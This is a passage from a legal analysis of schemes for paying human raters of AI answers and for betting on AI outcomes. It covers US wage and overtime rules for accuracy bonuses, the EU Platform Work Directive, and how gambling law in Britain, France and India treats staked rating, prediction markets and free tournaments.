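A sponsor can avoid the shortfall by guaranteeing an hourly wage and paying a bonus for accuracy. Suppose a rater earns $8 an hour for 20 hours, plus a bonus of up to $120. Total pay would range from $160 to $280 depending on accuracy, and would never fall below the federal minimum.

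An unearned bonus, like an endowment that hasn't vested, doesn't yet belong to the rater. California's Supreme Court relied on a similar distinction in 2007, when it allowed a grocery chain to subtract store expenses in calculating a profit-sharing bonus, while employees still received all their promised regular wages. New York's highest court held in 2008 that an employer could subtract some costs in calculating a commission before the employee had earned it. A sponsor should therefore use the scoring formula to determine how much bonus the rater earns, rather than award a bonus and later take part of it back.

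The sponsor could also pay by score alone, but it would have to check each rater's total against the hours worked. Under the cheaper version of the scoring rule described earlier, a rater who is 80% confident earns an average of 84 cents per judgment. That comes to $7.56 an hour at nine judgments an hour, but only $6.72 at eight, which is below the minimum wage, so the sponsor would have to make up the difference.

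Bonuses can raise the cost of overtime. An employer calculates overtime from the "regular rate", which includes most bonuses promised in advance. If a rater works 50 hours at $10 an hour and earns a $100 bonus for accuracy that week, the regular rate rises from $10 to $12 ($600 divided by 50 hours). The extra half-time pay owed for the 10 overtime hours then rises from $50 to $60.

| | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
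|---|---|---|
| Pay for 50 hours at $10 | $500 | $500 |
| Accuracy bonus | $0 | $100 |
| Regular rate | $10 | $12 |
| Extra half-rate for 10 overtime hours | $50 | $60 |
| Total | $550 | $660 |

The $100 bonus costs the sponsor $110. If the bonus covers a whole month, the sponsor may have to recalculate overtime for each week of that month. State formulas can increase the cost further.

An employer may leave a bonus out of the overtime calculation if it remains free to decide, near the end of the period, whether to pay the bonus and how much. But a scoring rule works because raters know the formula before they answer, so the sponsor can't use this exception without losing the incentive. It could instead pay the bonus as a fixed percentage of total earnings, including overtime, so that the bonus already includes the extra overtime pay. The percentage could depend on the rater's accuracy score.

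The same rules can affect a staff market (scheme D). If a company makes trading compulsory, as Bell suggested for avoiding gambling law, the time spent trading is working time. Cash winnings may also count towards the regular rate if they reward employees for the quality of their work. This matters little for salaried engineers, who are mostly exempt from overtime, but could matter for hourly support staff and raters.

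### The European presumption of employment

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, takes a different approach from the new US rule. It gave member states until December 2, 2026 to adopt laws that presume a worker is an employee if the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls them. The platform then has to prove otherwise. The directive covers online work as well as driving and delivery, and it applies to work done in the EU even if the company is American.

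The EU's presumption of employment is weaker than California's because the worker must first point to facts that indicate control. The European Commission had proposed that meeting any two of five criteria, such as electronic supervision of work, would trigger the presumption. The final text leaves the question to each country's law, so two raters who do identical work in different countries may be classified differently.

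Belgium and Portugal introduced presumptions for platform workers in 2023, before the directive existed. Spain's 2021 presumption covers only delivery riders, so it wouldn't help a rater. If a country misses the deadline, workers there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. A rater there would have to rely on existing employment law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

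Existing law can be enough to make a crowdworker an employee. In 2020, Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled that a man who photographed and checked shop displays for a crowdwork platform was an employee. He had completed nearly 3,000 small tasks in 11 months. He could refuse any task, but users who completed more tasks reached higher levels, which let them accept several tasks at once and made the work more worthwhile. The court thought this system effectively induced him to work regularly. A staked-rating company could face a similar argument if it pays higher rewards to people who lock up tokens for a year, as Sapien's design does.

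Some of the directive's protections apply even to platform workers who really are self-employed. Only a person may decide to suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons if it refuses to pay for completed work. A smart contract that automatically confiscates a rater's whole stake may conflict with these rules if the loss is as serious as a suspension. The directive probably doesn't cover free tournaments, because it applies to platforms that organize paid work.

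## How do other countries treat the same schemes?

A public market in AI rankings could operate legally in London with a gambling license. In Paris it would be illegal gambling, and in Mumbai its operator could go to prison. None of these places has a law specifically on AI bets, and no court there seems to have ruled on one. The rules come from statutes written for other kinds of betting and from regulators' decisions about prediction markets in general.

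### Britain: betting on whether something is true

The definition of betting in Britain's *Gambling Act 2005* fits bets on AI answers unusually well. It covers making or accepting a bet on the outcome of an event, on the likelihood of something happening, or on "whether anything is or is not true". A stake on whether a chatbot gave the right drug dose easily falls into the third category. A bet can also count when the event is over and one party already knows the result, so a sponsor would gain little by arguing that the answer was already right or wrong before anyone staked money.

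The *Gambling Act 2005* doesn't define exactly what a "bet" is, but its explanatory notes give the traditional meaning, "the staking of money or other value on the outcome of a doubtful issue". Staked rating (scheme A) fits that description, and the American tests of skill and chance don't matter here. The sponsor's best argument is again that the stake is a deposit against careless work, not a bet.

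If the argument fails, the sponsor needs a license, and which kind depends on who receives the lost stakes. A sponsor that keeps them is acting as a bookmaker, while one that divides them among the winners is running what the Act calls pool betting.

Charging a flat entry fee and promising fixed prizes helped fantasy-sports operators in the United States, but it doesn't help in Britain. Under the Act, people are also betting if they must pay to enter a competition, must guess whether something will happen or is true, and can win a prize for guessing well. Guessing includes "predicting using skill or judgment". Paying £5 to enter a prize contest to predict next month's top AI model is therefore betting, however skilled the entrants are.

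It is less clear whether a £5 contest to judge finished AI answers is betting. Someone who looks up the correct dose to check an answer isn't guessing. If checking facts counted as guessing, a quiz night with an entry fee would be betting too. But if the questions are so easy that nearly everyone who pays can answer them correctly, and the organizer then draws the winner at random, the contest is a lottery.

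A free forecasting tournament (scheme E) avoids the rules on betting and lotteries because nobody pays to enter. It could still count as "gaming", which means playing a game of chance for a prize. Legal 500, a guide to law firms and national laws, notes that a person can be gaming without risking any loss, and that a game that involves both chance and skill counts as a game of chance. The organizer would have to argue that forecasting isn't playing a game, which should be easy if entrants only submit probabilities about release dates.

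### Why a British operator would rather be a bookmaker

Two regulators share responsibility for prediction markets in Britain. The Gambling Commission licenses betting, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates financial products.

Enright (2026), the Gambling Commission's director of strategy, wrote in February that current prediction markets resemble betting exchanges, where customers bet against each other. Britain has had such exchanges since 2000. He thought prediction markets would probably need the same "betting intermediary" license, and that an operator couldn't avoid this by calling its product something other than gambling. In *Gambling*, a minister's written answer to Parliament in March, Murray (2026) said more firmly that any prediction market would require the license. Bloomberg Law's *Matchbook to Launch UK Prediction Markets Ahead of US Entry* (2025) reported that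 Matchbook, a betting exchange, would open a prediction market in Britain in January 2026 as a "road test" for the United States.

The minister's answer was too simple for contracts on financial events. According to the law firm Katten, the FCA said in a March 2026 report that contracts on sporting or political outcomes fall under gambling law, while those on "financial or certain climatic events" fall under financial law. The FCA treats the financial ones as binary options, which pay a fixed sum or nothing. It has banned firms from selling these to retail customers (ordinary members of the public) since April 2019.

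A contract on which model leads Arena is probably a bet, because a ranking of chatbots isn't a financial event. A contract on an AI company's share price would be a binary option. A contract on the release date of a listed company's main model is between the two but closer to a bet, because a launch affects financial markets but isn't itself a financial event.

Kalshi wants its contracts to count as derivatives, but a British operator has reason to want its contracts to count as bets, because Britain bars the sale of all-or-nothing derivatives to the public and requires only a license for bets. The operator is also less likely to face both sets of rules at once, because the Act generally doesn't treat a transaction as a bet if financial law already regulates it.

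The FCA may relax its ban. HM Treasury (2026) published the record of an April meeting at which the FCA's chief executive said the regulator was considering whether to do more work on access to these products. In September, Unchained, a crypto news site, reported that the FCA had talked to trading platforms about easing the ban but hadn't changed any rule. SBC News also expected the FCA to look at the subject again (*Prediction markets look to UK as FCA reviews future of binary options*, 2026). A change would matter for contracts on AI companies' finances, but probably not for contracts on rankings.

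### The European Union: a financial product, a bet, or both

EU countries license gambling separately, but they share a law on investment markets called MiFID II. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) explained how that law applies to event contracts in *On the application of the national product intervention measures on binary options* (July 3, 2026). In ESMA's reading, an event contract is a financial instrument only if its question relates to something on a list in MiFID II. Every member state has banned the sale of binary options to retail customers, and the bans cover any event contract that is a financial instrument and pays all or nothing. An operator that offers such contracts only to professional investors still needs authorization as an investment firm.

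The list mostly covers things like currencies, interest rates and commodities, but it ends with a catch-all for derivatives on other "indices and measures" that have the characteristics of financial derivatives. Someone could argue that an Arena score is such a measure, especially if a large exchange lists contracts on it. The operator could reply that Arena measures what voters like, not the price of anything. ESMA's statement didn't discuss AI, and according to Fintech and Digital Assets, a law firm's blog, it left the boundary between financial and gambling law uncertain.

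The uncertainty matters less to an operator without any license, which would be breaking the law either way. ESMA says that event contracts may also be bets under national law. Contracts issued as crypto tokens may come under the EU's rules on crypto-assets if they aren't financial instruments. An operator can't avoid these rules by renaming the product or paying customers interest on the money they put up.

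In November 2024, **France**'s gambling regulator, the ANJ, began to look at Polymarket as a possible unauthorized gambling site. Polymarket responded by blocking transactions from France. The ANJ's *Prediction market platforms* (February 2026) said that prediction markets are illegal gambling in France and that Kalshi had introduced a similar block.

People got around Polymarket's block, and anyone in France could still see its odds. According to the ANJ's *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), the site had 205,057 unique visitors from France in June 2026. On July 16, the ANJ ordered French internet providers to block the whole site, on the grounds that its homepage advertised illegal gambling. Anyone who advertises an illegal gambling site, or publishes its odds to promote it, risks a fine of €100,000. A company that showed French users live odds from an unlicensed AI market,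 with a link to the betting page, could therefore be fined even if it took no bets itself.

The ANJ's decisions concerned public markets (scheme C), but French law could easily cover staked rating too. The Internal Security Code treats an offer to the public as gambling if participants must make a financial sacrifice in the hope of a gain that depends even partly on chance. Its ban on gambling also covers games of skill, and a payment counts as a sacrifice even if the organizer may refund it later. A sponsor therefore couldn't avoid the ban by returning the stakes of raters who were right. A free tournament should fall outside the definition because entrants make no financial sacrifice.

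By February 2026, Germany, Belgium, Romania, the Netherlands, Poland, Greece, Cyprus and Portugal had also blocked Polymarket, as had two non-EU countries, Switzerland and Ukraine. Spain temporarily blocked Polymarket and Kalshi in May, according to SoloAzar, a gambling news site. In June, nine European gambling regulators issued a joint statement against unlicensed prediction markets. Australia seems to take a similar approach, since its regulator blacklisted Polymarket in August 2025.

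### India: the stake matters and skill doesn't

India has gone further than any of these countries. *The Promotion and Regulation of Online Gaming Act, 2025* (India Code) bans offering an "online money game". That means any online game that people pay or stake money to play in the hope of winning money, "irrespective of whether such game is based on skill, chance, or both". Stakes include tokens that players buy. Anyone who offers such a game risks up to three years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million rupees, or both, and a second conviction carries at least three years in prison. The Act sets no penalty for playing. It took effect on May 1, 2026.

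The law had closed much of India's own industry before then. Indian "opinion-trading" apps let users stake small sums on yes-or-no questions about cricket, politics and other news. According to BasisPoint Insight's *Gaming Ban Pushes India’s Traders Offshore*, the securities regulator warned in April 2025 that these contracts weren't securities, so investors couldn't expect the protection of securities law. Fazal (2025) reported in *Opinion Trading platform Probo shuts operations in India* that one of these apps, Probo, closed on August 21, the day Parliament passed the Act. Government investigators had already searched the company in July in a money-laundering inquiry, so the ban may not have been the only reason it closed.

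Many users then moved to foreign sites. ThePrint's *Polymarket, Kalshi to go dark in India* (2026) reported in May that the government had ordered a block on Polymarket and was preparing one on Kalshi. According to the article, the government would probably use its general power to block websites instead of the gaming law. That would leave open whether a prediction market is legally a "game".

Staked rating raises the same question. The Act defines an online game as a game played on a device over the internet, but doesn't define "game". A sponsor could argue that checking a medical answer is work. If that argument failed, the sponsor couldn't escape the Act by arguing that rating takes skill. The Act allows a new authority to decide whether an online game is a money game, and operators can ask it for a decision. But a sponsor that applied would be close to admitting that its rating system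 is a game.

A free tournament isn't a money game, because entrants stake nothing, but its classification is otherwise unclear. The Act permits "online social games" only if their sole purpose is entertainment, recreation or developing skills, and a company that runs a tournament to get useful forecasts has another purpose. An official told ThePrint that platforms that pay out money but take none in belong with e-sports. Yet under the Act, an e-sport must be part of a multi-sports event and officially registered, conditions that a forecasting tournament is unlikely to meet. According to BestMediaInfo's *SC demands centre's response on online gaming law*, Supreme Court judges hinted at a 2025 hearing that ordinary competitions might be exempt. This wasn't a ruling, but it favors the organizer.

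Gaming companies are challenging the ban in India's Supreme Court. They argue that it is arbitrary, that it violates their right to carry on a business, and that India's constitution leaves betting to the states. Telangana Today's *Supreme Court to hear challenges against Online Gaming Act* (2026) reported on August 5 that the court had agreed to hold a final hearing. The court had apparently not ruled by early December.

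Two other rulings have made the companies' case harder. Supreme Court Observer's *Challenge to the Promotion and Regulation of Online Gaming Act, 2025* says the court upheld a ban in the state of Tamil Nadu and said that the right to carry on a business doesn't protect betting on games of skill. Outlook Respawn's *SC Upholds 28% GST on Online Money Gaming, Fantasy, Casinos* (2026) reports that the court held in a tax case that a game becomes betting once someone stakes money on an uncertain outcome.

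Neither ruling settles whether Parliament had the power to pass a national ban. If the companies win on that point, state laws would matter again. Some states license online games of skill, while Tamil Nadu bans those played for money, so a sponsor of staked rating would face rules that vary by state, much as in the United States.

### The three schemes compared

In this table, "regulator" means that a regulator or government has taken a position on similar markets, and "statute" means that the entry is a prediction based on the law's wording. No entry is based on a court ruling about the scheme itself.

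| Scheme | Britain | France | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Staked rating | Probably betting, so needs a license (statute) | Probably illegal gambling (statute) | Banned if rating counts as a game (statute) |
| C. Public market in AI rankings | Needs a betting license (regulator) | Illegal gambling (regulator) | Illegal (regulator) |
| E. Free tournament | Probably not gambling (statute) | Probably not gambling (statute) | Probably allowed, but hard to classify (statute) |

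### Recruiting raters across borders

Suppose a company in California recruits raters in London, Paris and Bengaluru, and each stakes $8 on whether reviewers will accept an AI answer. The company probably has to follow the gambling law of each rater's country as well as American law. It can't avoid this by writing into the contract that California law applies, because a private agreement doesn't override another country's criminal law.

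British law covers a foreign operator if people use its service in Britain and the operator knows or should know this, according to the UK government's text of *Provision of facilities for gambling*. A rating company could hardly claim not to know it had users there, because it needs its raters' details to pay them. The *Gambling Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* (2005) give a maximum sentence of 51 weeks in England and Wales. India's Act also applies to services that operate from abroad.

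Neither country could easily prosecute executives who stay in California, but India can block the company's website and punish banks that process payments for a banned game. The Act also holds the people in charge of a company's business responsible for its offenses, so managers in a local office would be at greater legal risk than those abroad.

**Geographic blocking** means refusing users who appear to be in a certain country. It reduces illegal betting and helps an operator show that it isn't seeking customers there. Enright asked unlicensed operators to make sure they don't target or deal with consumers in Britain, and a working block is an obvious way to do that.

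Users can easily get around a block based only on internet addresses by using a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be somewhere else. TechRadar reported that India's government has told VPN providers to block banned betting sites or risk losing their legal protection from liability for what their users do. The ANJ has said it will look for identity and location checks that happen early and are hard to evade. A company should therefore check users' identity and location before showing them a betting page, rather than when they try to place a bet.

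Rating companies can check where their users are more easily than anonymous crypto markets can, since they can compare a rater's identity document, bank account and internet address. Checking only at sign-up isn't enough, because British law depends on where people use the service. A rater from Texas who stakes $8 during a holiday in London could make the company subject to that law.

A license from one country may not help much in another. Gibraltar, a British territory with many gambling companies, has created a separate license for prediction markets. Under the Government of Gibraltar's *Prediction Market Regulations 2026* (2026), an activity that follows the rules doesn't count as betting merely because it is a prediction market. The application costs £30,000, according to Caetano's *Gibraltar Enacts Prediction Market Fees and Duties Regulations 2026* (2026). But in *Gibraltar licenses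 first prediction markets operator in potentially controversial move*, Focus Gaming News expects Britain's Gambling Commission to act against any Gibraltar operator that targets British customers without a British license.

A company that wants to keep its foreign raters could pay them bonuses for accuracy and use stakes only where the law allows them. It would still have to follow local labor law, including the EU's Platform Work Directive. It should also be careful when comparing the two groups' results, because stakes lead raters to skip the hardest answers and so may make them look more accurate than colleagues who are no worse at the job.
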